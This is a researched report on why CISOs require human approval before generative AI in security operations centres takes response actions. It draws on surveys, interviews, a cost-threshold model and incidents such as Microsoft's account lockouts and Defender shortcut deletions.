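# Why security leaders hesitate to automate responses to generative cybersecurity AI outputs

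## What is generative cybersecurity AI, and what is the hesitation about?

Generative cybersecurity AI is generative AI applied to security work. *4 Ways Generative AI Will Impact CISOs and Their Teams* (D'Hoinne and Litan, 2023), a research note from the advisory firm Gartner, defines it as techniques that learn a representation of artifacts from existing security data, or through simulation, and then generate new artifacts. An artifact can be a piece of code, a detection rule, a summary of an alert or a recommended response. Most of these products are built around a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and produces text, code or tool commands. An LLM connected to other software, so that it can search a log or lock an account, is usually called an agent.

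D'Hoinne and Litan's team reviewed more than 30 vendor announcements and found two frequent uses: assistants for writing secure code, and chatbots for security operations. A chatbot that recommends locking an account could also lock it automatically if it were connected to the system that controls accounts. Many chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for an organisation's security, have chosen not to allow this. They let the model recommend actions but require a person to approve them.

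### The security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Some organisations run their own, and others buy the service from a provider. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides the work into detection, analysis and response. Detection is already largely automatic. Software watches network traffic and logs, and raises an alert when it finds a known signature or a departure from normal behaviour. Analysis starts with triage, in which a junior ("Tier 1") analyst works out whether the alert is real and how serious it is, then closes it or passes it to a more experienced colleague. Response means containing the attack, removing the attacker and repairing any damage.

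Security operations center (SOC) teams receive more alerts than they can read. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, cite a global study in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners between January 2025 and April 2026, and the CISOs among them described automation as a necessity at such volumes. The long-standing pressure to automate therefore comes from the same security leaders who hesitate to do it.

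### One case, from alert to action

Suppose a finance employee logs in from Cologne at nine in the morning, and the same account logs in from Singapore forty minutes later. Microsoft calls this pattern "impossible travel" and defines it as activity from distant locations within a shorter time than it would take to travel between them. According to its documentation, the pattern might indicate that a second person is using the same credentials.

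Innocent causes of impossible travel alerts are common. *Detecting and Remediating Impossible Travel* (assafyatziv, 2022), a post on Microsoft's security blog, gives the example of a laptop at home that sends some traffic directly to the internet and the rest through a company network in another country. A traveller's phone can also switch between local Wi-Fi and a roaming connection that appears to come from home. Microsoft's detection therefore compares the two sessions before it raises an alert, checking the devices and network providers involved, the user's learned habits, and whether the login came from a registered device or passed multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). According to the post, changes such as discounting failed logins and suppressing VPN addresses cut false positives by almost 75%. The post gives no figure for how many of the remaining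 alerts are false.

In the Singapore case, the alert goes through, and an LLM does the work a Tier 1 analyst would otherwise do. It retrieves the sign-in records, the list of registered devices, and the log of the account's activity after the second login. Say it finds an unregistered device, no multifactor check, and a new mailbox rule that forwards the employee's mail to an outside address. It writes a summary, concludes that someone has probably stolen the password, and recommends disabling the account.

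A person or an automated system must then decide whether to disable the account. Doing so would stop a thief who is reading the finance department's mail if the recommendation is right, but a mistake would lock an employee on a business trip out of her work, perhaps in the middle of a payment run.

Microsoft documents one such product, the Identity Risk Management Agent, which was still in preview in mid-2026. It investigates up to 100 risky users per run, writes a risk summary for each and suggests a remedy. No remedy takes effect until an administrator approves it. Thurner and colleagues interviewed a CISO at a company with more than 150,000 employees who had already deployed an LLM application to triage (sort) this same alert. The interview doesn't establish that the application locks accounts by itself. One analyst in the same study thought a wrongly locked account "not a big deal", because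 an administrator can unlock it the next day, and feared delay more. Another considered automated actions too risky.

### Playbooks and models

SOCs automated responses long before LLMs existed. They use software that runs playbooks, which are workflows with steps fixed in advance. A playbook for the login case might end all sessions, disable the account and open a ticket if the alert is for impossible travel, the device is unregistered and the login skipped multifactor authentication. The same inputs always lead to the same action, and anyone can read the rule to see why the software disabled an account.

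A person has also approved that action, but in advance. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that a playbook goes into use after at least two people have agreed to it. Their agreement covers every later case that meets the conditions. Approving cases in advance is also the method's weakness because, as Mohsin and colleagues point out, rigid rules often fail on attack patterns that the people who wrote them did not foresee. The playbook above has no branch for the mailbox rule or for an approved travel request that would explain the whole thing.

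An LLM can take both into account if it has access to the mailbox log and the travel system. It interprets the records and recommends steps for that particular case. But no one has seen that sequence of steps before, and no earlier approval covers it. The interpretation can also go wrong in ways that a rule would not. A SOC manager in the interviews described an LLM that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night fit the pattern and the model had no information about the backup schedule.

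D'Hoinne and Litan list writing playbooks among the uses of generative AI. This report treats a playbook that an LLM drafts and two people check like any other playbook. The hesitation concerns response actions that follow directly from a model's output, with no person approving the particular case, rather than automation in general.

### Four levels of autonomy

Four levels describe most arrangements for how much a model may do on its own. Mohsin and colleagues use a similar scale, adapted from the standard for self-driving cars, with an additional Level 0 for work done without automation.

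| Level | What happens in the login case | Nearest level in Mohsin and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommend only | The model reports its finding. An analyst opens the administration console and disables the account, or leaves it alone. | Level 1, decision support |
| Act after approval | The system prepares the command and holds it until an analyst accepts. | Level 2, action with human approval |
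| Act alone within set limits | The system disables ordinary accounts at once, but needs approval for administrators and executives. | Level 3, conditional autonomy |
| Act alone generally | The system disables any account that the model classes as stolen. People audit the results afterwards. | Level 4, full autonomy |

The first two levels look alike to the analyst, who decides in both, but the software has different permissions. At "recommend only" it needs only to read logs, whereas at "act after approval" it already has permission to disable accounts but must wait for approval. Moving to the third level can be as simple as removing the approval step for some types of account.

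"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for the approval step, but writers use it loosely. Mohsin and colleagues use it in the heading of their Level 3, though they describe analysts at that level as supervising from a distance and stepping in only for exceptions. If an employee were locked out at that level, no person would have looked at her case. "Approval step" is the safer term for the point where a person must accept a recommended action before it runs.

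### Gartner's forecast of June 2023

D'Hoinne, Litan and a third author published their note on 29 June 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT. They expected vendors to begin experimenting in 2024 with systems in which a generative model produces a remedy for newly detected malware and several autonomous agents carry it out, for example by quarantining a machine or deleting unopened emails. They thought the promise was too good for buyers or vendors to pass up, "if it works".

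They wrote that the main challenge with automated response is "the accountability of stakeholders, not the absence of ...". They added that security leaders would be more hesitant to automate action directly from the output because the models' mechanisms and data sources lack transparency. Being unable to explain and document a response would "limit (but not fully stop)" automation, especially in critical operations and among first-line staff.

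The note therefore said that organisations would need mandatory approval workflows and detailed documentation until they trusted the system enough to increase automation step by step. For generative AI applications more broadly, it recommended introducing automated actions gradually, with accuracy metrics in place beforehand, and making sure that staff could quickly reverse any automated action. In its list of cybersecurity trends for the year, Gartner (2026) still advised human-in-the-loop frameworks for AI-supported SOC work.

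"Enough trust" carries a good deal of this advice, and the note doesn't define it. Mohsin and colleagues offer one way to make the idea explicit. They score autonomy as

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T),

where C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the trust in the system, all between 0 and 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Trust is in turn a weighted average of explainability, past performance and low uncertainty. Take the login case with, purely for illustration, C = 0.4, R = 0.6 and both weights at 0.5. With no trust at all, A comes to 0.5, which falls in their Level 2, action with approval. Trust of 0.4 raises it to 0.7, the bottom of Level 3, and trust of 0.8 raises it to 0.9, where full autonomy begins.

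The formula expresses Gartner's "incrementally" as arithmetic, which makes the idea's omissions easier to see. When T reaches 1, the formula gives full autonomy regardless of risk, whether the action affects a hospital's main server or a trainee's mailbox. It also has no term for who is accountable when the action is wrong, which D'Hoinne and Litan had named as the main challenge.

Their claim was an analyst firm's forecast, based on client inquiries and vendor announcements, not a measured finding. The note has 22 references, mostly to vendor pages, press reports and papers, but none supports the passage on accountability. Its list of problems raised by CISO clients covers staff productivity, privacy and dependence on third parties, cost, the quality of outputs, and whether a model can match the best human teams. The list omits accountability, so the note doesn't show how many clients had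 mentioned it. Gartner licensed the text for distribution as a reprint, which ends with a notice that the contents are opinions and "should not be construed as statements of fact". The forecast may still be right, but each part of the explanation needs to be tested separately against other evidence.

**Accountability** is about who is responsible for the action. Suppose the system disables the finance employee's account, the Singapore login turns out to be her own phone on a VPN, and a payment deadline passes. A CISO interviewed by Thurner and colleagues said the blame for an LLM's mistake could fall on the analyst, the SOC manager, the CISO or the vendor. Even a perfectly transparent model would not settle which of them is responsible.

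**Explanation** concerns how much anyone can find out about why the model recommended the action. The summary in the login case cites an unregistered device and a forwarding rule, but a model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its output. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's preliminary draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) describes AI systems in general as more opaque and harder to predict than other computer systems, and their faults as harder to diagnose and document. Explanation bears on accountability because a CISO who has to defend a decision needs a record of how it was made, although a contract can settle who pays for a mistake even if nobody can explain it.

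**Data** covers two things that Gartner's phrase "data sources" does not distinguish. The first is the material the vendor used to train the model, which the buyer usually can't inspect. The second is the run-time context, meaning the logs, asset lists and business information the model receives for each case. The backup error came from missing context that the SOC could have supplied, so disclosing the training data would not have prevented it.

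In the same sentence, Gartner also denies that technical capability is what holds automation back. The practitioners in the interviews would not all agree. Most stressed that integration depends on reliable output, and they generally rated high-impact work such as incident analysis as not yet feasible for LLMs, although about half blamed the unreliability on poor context rather than the model. These are the perceptions of 25 people, mostly in Western Europe, who volunteered to talk about LLMs, and some of the interviews predate the current models by more than a year. They are still a reason to include doubt about the model's accuracy among the possible causes of the hesitation.

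## How far do organisations let AI act without approval?

Most organisations that use AI in security operations require approval before it acts. In the largest survey to ask about permission directly, 14% of respondents said that AI in their SOC could act independently. In a later survey, 30% said their agents had high or full autonomy, and another 23% let agents act within set limits. Figures for the use of AI agents vary even more, from 6% to 74%, and combining them with figures about permission would be misleading.

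Nearly all of these numbers come from companies that sell the products they ask about. Darktrace (*The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026) sells software that can contain attacks by itself, Splunk (*The CISO Report*, 2026) sells log-analysis and security software, and Torq (*The 2026 AI SOC Leadership Report*, 2026) sells SOC automation. Strike48, which sells AI agents for SOCs, published *2026 State of Agentic Security* (2026) in May and a follow-up for the second half of the year, which Infosecurity Magazine reported. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* covers a survey by Dropzone AI, whose agents investigate alerts. The SANS Institute, a training organisation, has less to gain from the answers to its tenth annual SOC survey, which Crowley (2026) presents in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, though Dataminr's own page for the report (2026) names Dataminr as a sponsor.

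| Survey | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darktrace | 1,540 security leaders and staff in 14 countries, October–November 2025 | Level of AI autonomy in the SOC | 14% acts independently; 70% acts with approval; 13% only recommends; 2% no role; 1% not sure |
| Splunk | 650 CISOs in nine countries, July–August 2025 | Stage of adopting agentic AI | 6% fully adopted; 39% exploring |
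| Strike48, May 2026 | 100 CISOs, deputy CISOs and security directors | Agents for first-level (Tier 1) work | 84% think agents should do it; 22% are ready to automate it fully; 36% have an agent in production |
| Strike48, second half of 2026, in Infosecurity Magazine | 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US | Deployment and autonomy of agents | 74% have deployed agents; 30% allow high or full autonomy; 23% action within limits; 47% have people execute or approve first |
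| Crowley, for SANS | 444 SOC practitioners, with a separate survey of 69 senior executives | Use of AI or machine-learning tools | 79% use them; 36% have built them into a defined workflow |
| Torq | More than 450 CISOs and SOC leaders in four countries | Comfort with autonomy; use in triage | 72% comfortable up to medium severity; 35% use AI for triage |
| Dropzone AI, in ITPro | Size not published in the article | Use of AI, and the kind wanted | 39% in full production; 23% want AI that investigates alone; 22% want it with human approval |

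### Permission to act

Darktrace's question comes closest to the four levels of autonomy. Its "medium" level, AI that can act with human approval, corresponds to "act after approval". Its "high" level covers AI that can act independently, "including taking some remediation actions" (containing or repairing damage). Because of the word "some", this level is closest to acting alone within set limits. A company whose AI blocks suspicious web addresses on its own but needs approval before it acts on anyone's account would still belong in the 14%.

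The question also covers every kind of AI, not just generative AI. An older machine-learning product that cuts a connection when traffic looks abnormal would count as acting independently, so the share of organisations that let generative AI respond automatically could be lower than 14%.

In August 2026, the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reprinted a Darktrace blog post, *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* states that 86% of respondents do not allow AI to take even small remediation actions without human oversight. This figure is not independent confirmation, because it comes from the same survey as the 14% and covers everyone else, including the 2% whose AI has no role in decisions and the 1% who weren't sure. The answers were about ten months old when the reprint appeared.

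Answers also varied by job. Among CISOs, 18% reported high autonomy and 5% said that AI only recommends actions, compared with 9% and 27% of threat analysts. Darktrace suspects that leaders believe their organisations have deployed the newest technology, while practitioners have a more realistic view. If the analysts are right, the headline figure of 14% is too high, because about three quarters of the sample were executives, directors, managers or team leads.

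The analysts are a small group, however. Darktrace lists 8% of its sample as operators, analysts or incident responders, or roughly 120 people, so the 9% would be about 11 people. (The role percentages add up to 112, which suggests that some people ticked more than one role.) The published method also doesn't pair CISOs with analysts from the same company, so the two groups may be describing different SOCs. Analysts might also not notice actions that never reach the queue.

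The SANS survey also gives some support to the idea that leaders have a more favourable view. Crowley found that 59% of executives and 32% of practitioners thought management paid close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff. But in a survey of 500 security professionals for the security company Rapid7 (2026), executives were 1.6 times more likely than operational managers to be highly concerned about how AI vendors handle their data.

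Strike48's later survey found that a much higher share of organisations, 53%, let agents do something without a person approving each action. That total combines the 30% that allow high or full autonomy with the 23% that allow it within defined limits. It is a fairer comparison with Darktrace's 14% than the 30% alone.

Part of the difference is probably real growth, because the surveys were up to a year apart and the models improved in that time. The questions also differ, since Darktrace's category specifies remediation, whereas an agent that "acts" in Strike48's sense might only close false alarms. Infosecurity Magazine refers to teams and "their agents", so the percentages may also exclude organisations that have none. If they cover only the 74% with agents deployed, the 53% falls to about 39% of all respondents. The remaining 47% is also ambiguous, because "preapproving" an action could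 mean accepting it in a particular case or agreeing beforehand to a whole class of cases, as SOCs do with playbooks.

### Using an agent and letting it act

Splunk surveyed CISOs in July and August 2025 and found that 6% had adopted agentic AI. In Darktrace's survey that October and November, 67% of respondents said it was part of their security stack, the security products an organisation runs. Adoption can't have grown elevenfold in three months, so the two questions must have measured different things.

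Splunk gave respondents four stages of adoption to choose from, ranging from "not using" to "fully adopted". It reports that only 6% of CISOs "are using" agentic AI, but a few pages later says that around one in five use agents for specific tasks, including containment and remediation. The 6% is therefore most likely the share who have fully adopted it, and ITPro's *CISOs are keen on agentic AI, but they're not going all-in yet* interprets the figure the same way. Darktrace asked which types of AI were in respondents' stacks, so some might have counted a product with a single agent feature that nobody had switched on. Darktrace warns that some respondents may be misidentifying the types of AI they use, and that executives may be more susceptible to vendors' exaggerated claims.

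In the SANS survey, 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Crowley describes the other users as using AI individually, without structure or systematic checking. The 79% therefore covers everything from an analyst who pastes a log into a chatbot to a SOC whose agent locks accounts.

Figures from other surveys measure different levels of AI adoption, but none shows what the AI is permitted to do. Torq reports that 94% of organisations use AI in the SOC "in some capacity". Prophet Security (2026), a vendor that surveyed 250 professionals, found 40% using it in daily work and 56% still evaluating or piloting it. According to a release from the security provider Foresite (2026), the research firm Omdia found that 52% of organisations with SOCs have deployed agentic AI and that 25% formally assess every such investment.

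AI described as "autonomous" does not necessarily change accounts or servers. In Dropzone AI's survey, 39% of respondents used AI for autonomous investigations. Brett Candon, a vice president of the company, told ITPro that its agents are read-only and have no privileges to act in the customer's environment. They only collect evidence, so in the login case an analyst would still have to disable the account.

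"Automated response" can include systems with no AI in them, such as fixed playbooks. A separate SANS survey, on AI rather than SOCs, covered 536 practitioners and 57 leaders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*. *A SOC Leader's Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey*, from the automation vendor Swimlane, gives the survey's figure for automated incident response as 39% adoption. Because that category can include fixed playbooks, we can't assume the 39% measures the same permission as Darktrace's 14%. The guide also concludes that only 37% trust AI, by subtracting from 100% the 63% who reported significant shortcomings in AI's detection or response. But people who reported no significant shortcomings may still not trust AI to act.

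Strike48's two surveys put deployment of AI agents at 36% in May and 74% later in the year. Infosecurity Magazine presents this as a trend. Use of agents very likely rose during 2026, but the surveys can't be used to measure by how much because they sampled different groups. The May survey covered 100 CISOs, deputy CISOs and security directors, while the later one covered 534 security and IT leaders in organisations with at least 200 employees. The wording may also have changed, from agents "running in production" to agents "deployed".

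### What leaders say they would accept

In Strike48's May survey, 84% agreed that agents should be handling first-level SOC work, but only 22% were ready to fully automate even the most basic tasks. In its press release, Strike48 (2026) calls this a 62-point gap between what leaders believe should happen and what they are willing to deploy.

But the two answers are compatible, because a CISO can want an agent to do first-level work and a person to check it. Most respondents to Darktrace's survey reported that arrangement. First-level work is mostly triage, so the 22% doesn't measure how many would let an agent disable an account. With 100 respondents, chance alone could shift that figure by about eight points in either direction, even in a random sample.

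Leaders in Torq's survey appear more willing to let AI act, with 72% of teams comfortable with fully autonomous AI on incidents of medium severity and below, which make up the bulk of the workload. That comfort may not carry over into practice, since 97% were confident that AI could handle triage but only 35% used it for that. Torq attributes the gap to existing tools, which it says give teams no way to set thresholds and adjust them as confidence grows. Torq sells a platform that it says does this, and the gap could equally mean that leaders are confident in AI generally but cautious about using it on their own networks.

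The same respondents said that analysts spend an average of 8.6 hours a week overseeing AI outputs, more than a fifth of a 40-hour week. Torq sees those hours as a sign that the analyst's role is moving from execution to judgement. They are also time spent on keeping people involved, and would fall if fewer outputs needed checking.

In Dropzone AI's survey, 23% wanted AI to investigate alerts from end to end on its own, and 22% wanted it to do so with human approval. Omdia's survey for Rapid7 found that 92% agreed human oversight "remains essential". That is weak evidence that they want a human to approve each action, because a manager who reads a weekly audit of automatic actions is also overseeing them.

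Automation is easier to accept for some kinds of security work than for others. The security company Kai (2026) surveyed 500 CISOs about vulnerability management, which means finding and fixing weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and 32% already permitted automated remediation. This figure isn't comparable with the SOC figures, because installing a software update early is a different decision from isolating a server on suspicion. Kai announced its own automatic remediation product in the same release as the survey results.

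### The puzzle in the explainability figures

Darktrace's survey results on explainability seem contradictory. 89% of respondents said they have good visibility into the reasoning behind AI outputs, and 88% were confident they could explain those outputs to business decision-makers and regulators. Yet 74% said they are limiting AI's autonomy in their SOC until explainability improves. At least 63% must therefore have reported both good visibility into the reasoning and limits on autonomy until explainability improves.

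These answers may be compatible because they concern different uses of an explanation. An analyst who sees "unregistered device, no multifactor check, new forwarding rule" can start checking the case, and may well call that good visibility. If no one is going to check, the explanation has to be good enough to justify the action by itself. A clear explanation is not enough, because the reasons it gives may not be the ones that determined the output.

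Another likely explanation is that people tend to agree with survey statements that sound reasonable, as all of these do. The 74% statement, at least as Darktrace reports it, also combines two claims, that the organisation limits AI's autonomy and that it does so because of explainability. A CISO who requires approval because she fears being blamed for a mistake has no obvious way to answer, but she will probably agree, since she does limit autonomy and would hardly object to better explanations. The figure is good evidence that most respondents restrict AI, but much weaker evidence of their reasons.

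Lack of trust is the most common reason in the surveys, but it could cover nearly all the reasons Gartner wanted to separate when it claimed that accountability is the main obstacle. In Kai's survey, 52% named lack of trust in automated decisions as a barrier to broader automation, ahead of governance and compliance concerns at 43%. Trust in AI decisions was also the top barrier to integration in the SANS survey on AI, at 40%. In Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026), which is slightly more specific, 71% worried that an agent might do something unintended or harmful, 69% about hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and wrong answers, and 57% about action on incomplete or incorrect data.

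Those are mostly worries about the model being wrong, which fits poorly with Gartner's view that technical capability isn't the problem. But Strike48 sells agents with access to complete log data, and its post argues that problems with trust and data access hold leaders back. A survey with different answer options might have produced a different list.

### Interviews without a product to sell

Thurner and colleagues work at universities and research institutes, and a major academic security conference reviewed their study. German public research funds supported the study, but a company, nicos AG, also supported the first author. The 25 participants came from 17 organisations: seven analysts, nine security engineers, four CISOs, two SOC managers and three red teamers, who test defences by attacking them. Nineteen worked in the EU and six in the United States.

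The interviews lasted 79 minutes on average. Each participant listed possible uses for LLMs, placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility, and drew an ideal workflow for one of them. The interviewer then asked participants to argue against their own design and to rate five known risks of LLMs. Two researchers coded every transcript separately and resolved disagreements by discussion. Recruitment stopped after interviews 19 to 25 produced no substantial new themes.

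Most participants preferred assistance to automation. They valued LLMs for reports, summaries and other repetitive work. Even for triage, which they considered feasible, most wanted a tool that helps the analyst decide. Only a minority would trust a model to decide alone. The researchers attribute this preference mainly to fear of missing a real attack. Although the study was not designed to compare roles, managers stressed the value of automation and analysts the need for manual checks, a split similar to the one in Darktrace's data.

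The volunteers needed experience with LLMs to qualify, so they were probably keener on the technology than most of their colleagues. They still preferred assistance, which gives the finding some weight. However, the interviewers used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT as the reference point, and a participant who distrusts ChatGPT with an alert might trust an agent built to handle alerts and connected to the company's own records.

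The researchers marked whether each of these perceptions came from experience or expectation, but they marked a whole finding as experience-based if even one participant had experienced it. The reviewers objected that this can make a finding look better grounded than it is. The 25 interviews support the surveys on the direction of the preference, and they come from people with no product to promote, but they cannot establish what percentage of SOCs share it.

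### The vendors who see trust growing quickly

Some vendors think security teams are already becoming less cautious. In Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, a contributor from Exaforce, which sells an AI platform for SOCs, writes that he wrongly expected AI to spread more slowly in the SOC than almost any other security technology. He says a growing number of the organisations he speaks with start with an assistant whose recommendations an analyst approves, then let it act alone within boundaries as it builds a record of accurate conclusions.

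This is plausible, and the 53% in Strike48's later survey is consistent with it. But the organisations that talk to Exaforce are not a representative sample of the market, and the article's main example is evidence of trust in AI to investigate, with no response action involved. Invisible Technologies, a customer, used the platform to triage alerts and says it cut its average investigation time by 95%. In the one incident the article describes, the system traced suspicious activity to a shared employee workspace, and the team confirmed this innocent explanation.

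In a post that the Cloud Security Alliance reprinted, Darktrace argues that waiting for human approval delays the response, adds to analysts' workload and leaves gaps when the team is overwhelmed or unavailable. It says that removing the human from the loop "can buy back valuable time". Darktrace profits when customers accept this argument, but the delay is real and can be measured.

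## When is acting at once better than waiting for a person?

Darktrace bases its case for removing the approval step on the time that approval takes. A fair comparison also has to include the harm a wrong action does, which varies widely. A needless password reset takes an employee a few minutes, while wrongly disconnecting a factory's main server may lose a day's production. Whether it is better to act at once therefore depends on the action as much as on the model.

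### Comparing the two costs

Let p be the probability that a flagged case is a real attack, L the extra harm the attacker does while the action waits for approval, and D the disruption the action causes if the activity is harmless.

Acting at once costs D if the activity is harmless and nothing extra if the attack is real, so its expected cost is (1 − p)D. Waiting costs L if the attack is real. It costs nothing if the activity is harmless, because the approver rejects the action. The expected cost of waiting is therefore pL. Acting at once is better when (1 − p)D is smaller than pL, which rearranges to

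p > D/(D + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold p must exceed. If a mistake does as much harm as the delay, the threshold is 50%. If the delay does nine times as much harm as a mistake, the threshold is 10%.

This comparison assumes that the approver's time costs nothing, that the approver is always right, and that the action stops the attack. Approvers do make mistakes, which raises the expected loss from waiting above pL. Their time also costs money. If each approval costs c, the threshold falls to (D − c)/(D + L), and when c is larger than D, acting at once is better however unlikely the attack is. For example, moving a suspicious email to a folder where the recipient can retrieve it may well cost less than the five minutes an analyst would spend deciding whether to move it.

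### Why most flagged cases are harmless

Because real attacks are rare among alerts, p is far lower than a model's accuracy would suggest. In a hypothetical example, a system handles 10,000 alerts, of which 10 are real attacks. It catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alerts. On average, it flags 9.5 attacks and 99.9 harmless alerts, so p is 9.5 out of 109.4, or about 8.7%.

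There are about 10.5 false alarms for every real attack in that set of alerts. Acting at once is better only if delaying the response to a real attack does more than 10.5 times as much harm as acting on a false alarm.

One attack per thousand alerts is not an especially pessimistic assumption. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), the security company's threat hunters start from more than 14 million detection leads a day and send customers more than 36,000 notifications a year, or about one notification for every 140,000 leads. This ratio gives an idea of how much harmless activity surrounds each case worth reporting, but it can't be plugged into the formula because leads are rawer than the alerts in a SOC's queue and many of them can belong to one intrusion.

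The share of alerts that are real attacks also differs between networks. If an equally accurate system worked where one alert in 10,000 was an attack, p would fall to 0.9%. With 100 attacks per 10,000 alerts, p would rise to 49%. A vendor can tell a buyer how often its product catches attacks and raises false alarms, but the buyer has to find out how common attacks are among her own alerts.

Further evidence about a case can raise p a lot. In the login case, the LLM found a new rule that forwards the employee's mail to an outside address. The odds of an attack were 9.5 to 99.9, or about 0.095 to 1. If such rules are 25 times as common among stolen accounts as among innocent ones, the odds rise 25-fold to about 2.4 to 1, and p becomes 70%. This is the best argument for letting an LLM investigate before anyone decides what to do. But the calculation is valid only if the system hadn't already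 used the forwarding rule to flag the case. Otherwise, it counts the same evidence twice and makes p too high.

### One output, two actions

Now suppose the system can respond to a flagged case by either locking an account or isolating a production server. The costs are again invented.

| | Lock an account | Isolate a production server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disruption if harmless (D) | $200 | $200,000 |
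| Extra harm from waiting (L) | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Threshold, D/(D + L) | 3.8% | 66.7% |
| Share of flagged cases that are real (p) | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Cost of acting at once in all 109.4 flagged cases | about $20,000 | about $20 million |
| Cost of waiting in all of them | $47,500 | $950,000 |

Locking the account automatically is easily justified, even though more than nine in ten locked accounts belong to innocent people. Isolating the server automatically is far from justified. The model is equally accurate in both columns, so the same output can justify one automatic action but not another. For isolation to be worthwhile at these costs, the system would have to cut its false alarms from 1% of harmless alerts to less than 0.05%, or about one in 2,100.

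This explains much of the disagreement among the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed. The analyst who thought wrongly locking an account did little harm was talking about an action with a small D. The SOC manager whose LLM kept flagging the nightly backups was thinking of blocking a legitimate partner's domain or isolating a critical server. If that LLM had been able to isolate machines, it might have cut off the backup server every night. Both practitioners can be right, but a single policy for all automated responses would conflict with one of their views.

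Under the formula, an analyst who finds all automated actions too risky is right only if p is very low, or if even small actions do more harm than they seem to. For example, locking an account can do serious harm if it belongs to a nurse in the middle of a shift.

The interviews also contain advice that works for an LLM assisting a person but fails for one that acts automatically. Most participants thought that LLMs should lean towards false positives. One red teamer added that humans should then do the final verification, and his argument depends on that condition. Thurner and colleagues make the same assumption when they say that a person can review and discard a false positive, while a missed attack does far more harm. Without an approval step, nobody discards the false positive, and the automatic response can lock a legitimate user out.

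Suppose a vendor follows the advice and tunes the system to catch 99% of attacks, which makes it wrongly flag 5% of harmless alerts. It now flags 9.9 attacks and about 500 harmless cases, so p drops to 1.9%. That is below the 3.8% threshold even for locking an account. A SOC that removes the approval step should probably first have its system retuned to flag fewer harmless alerts, and accept that it will act on somewhat fewer attacks. The cases it no longer acts on could still go to an analyst.

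Missed attacks, which the participants feared most, do the same damage whether the system acts at once or waits for approval, because an approver sees only the cases that the system has flagged. Fear of missed attacks is a good reason to stop a model from closing alerts that no one else has read, but a much weaker reason to make it wait for approval before locking an account.

### How easily a mistake can be undone

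The disruption from a wrong action, D, is roughly the harm per hour multiplied by the hours until someone notices and repairs the mistake, so it depends partly on how easily the action can be reversed. D is small if the locked-out employee can prove who she is and restore her own access in ten minutes, but far larger if she has to wait until an administrator comes in on Monday.

Automatic actions by security products were disrupting users well before generative AI. Two failures at Microsoft, neither involving generative AI, illustrate the difference between a mistake that is easy to undo and one that isn't. An internal clean-up procedure caused the first, and a faulty detection rule caused the second.

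In *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025), an administrator describes finding his account blocked on Saturday 19 April 2025. Microsoft had installed a new component of Entra ID, its identity service, in his organisation's system. Within about a minute, at 05:01 UTC, the component revoked his login tokens (the stored proofs that keep a user signed in), and Entra ID listed his credentials as leaked. He suspected a false alarm but reset his password with the self-service tool and was able to work again.

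In a statement its support staff sent to other customers, Microsoft said it had discovered on the Friday that it was mistakenly logging some users' tokens. It said it invalidated those tokens as a precaution, which accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have been compromised. This explanation is second-hand, and Office 365 for IT Pros points out that its dates don't match, because Microsoft placed the alerts on the Sunday, a day after the lockouts.

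For this administrator, D was part of a Saturday morning. Only one account in his organisation was affected, but others reported several, and TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* describes mass lockouts across various organisations. Office 365 for IT Pros gives no total.

The number matters because the formula treats each mistake as a separate event. One fault in a shared system can produce thousands of mistakes in the same hour, leaving all the affected employees waiting for the same help desk. If one technician needs ten minutes to restore each account, the last of a thousand employees waits almost 167 working hours. D for the average employee is therefore much larger than for a single wrong lock. An LLM that many customers share could fail in the same way if a change to the model made it misread a common pattern everywhere at once.

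The Defender failure was harder to repair. *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) reports that on 13 January 2023, an update to Microsoft's Defender security software made one of its rules match harmless files. The rule, which was meant to stop Office macros (small programs inside documents) from calling certain Windows functions, deleted the files it matched, mainly the shortcuts people use to open programs.

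Microsoft corrected the rule in a later update, but this did not restore the shortcuts. Administrators also had to run a recovery script, which recreated the links for what Woodgate calls a significant subset of the affected applications. The changes took effect only after users logged out and in again. By 23 January the script had reached version 5.0, with later versions searching Windows backup copies for more of the missing files. ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update* reports that some users found Microsoft's scripts problematic and wrote their own.

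Losing a shortcut does little harm, and the programs themselves were still there. The harm came from the number of computers affected and the lack of an undo command. One of the queries Woodgate published for administrators checks whether the rule was triggered on more than 10,000 of an organisation's devices.

Customers could run this rule in block mode, where it acted on its matches, or in audit mode, where it only recorded them. The detection error was the same in both modes, but only customers using block mode lost files. The harm depended on whether the rule was allowed to act, and the same would be true of an LLM that could either recommend a deletion or carry it out.

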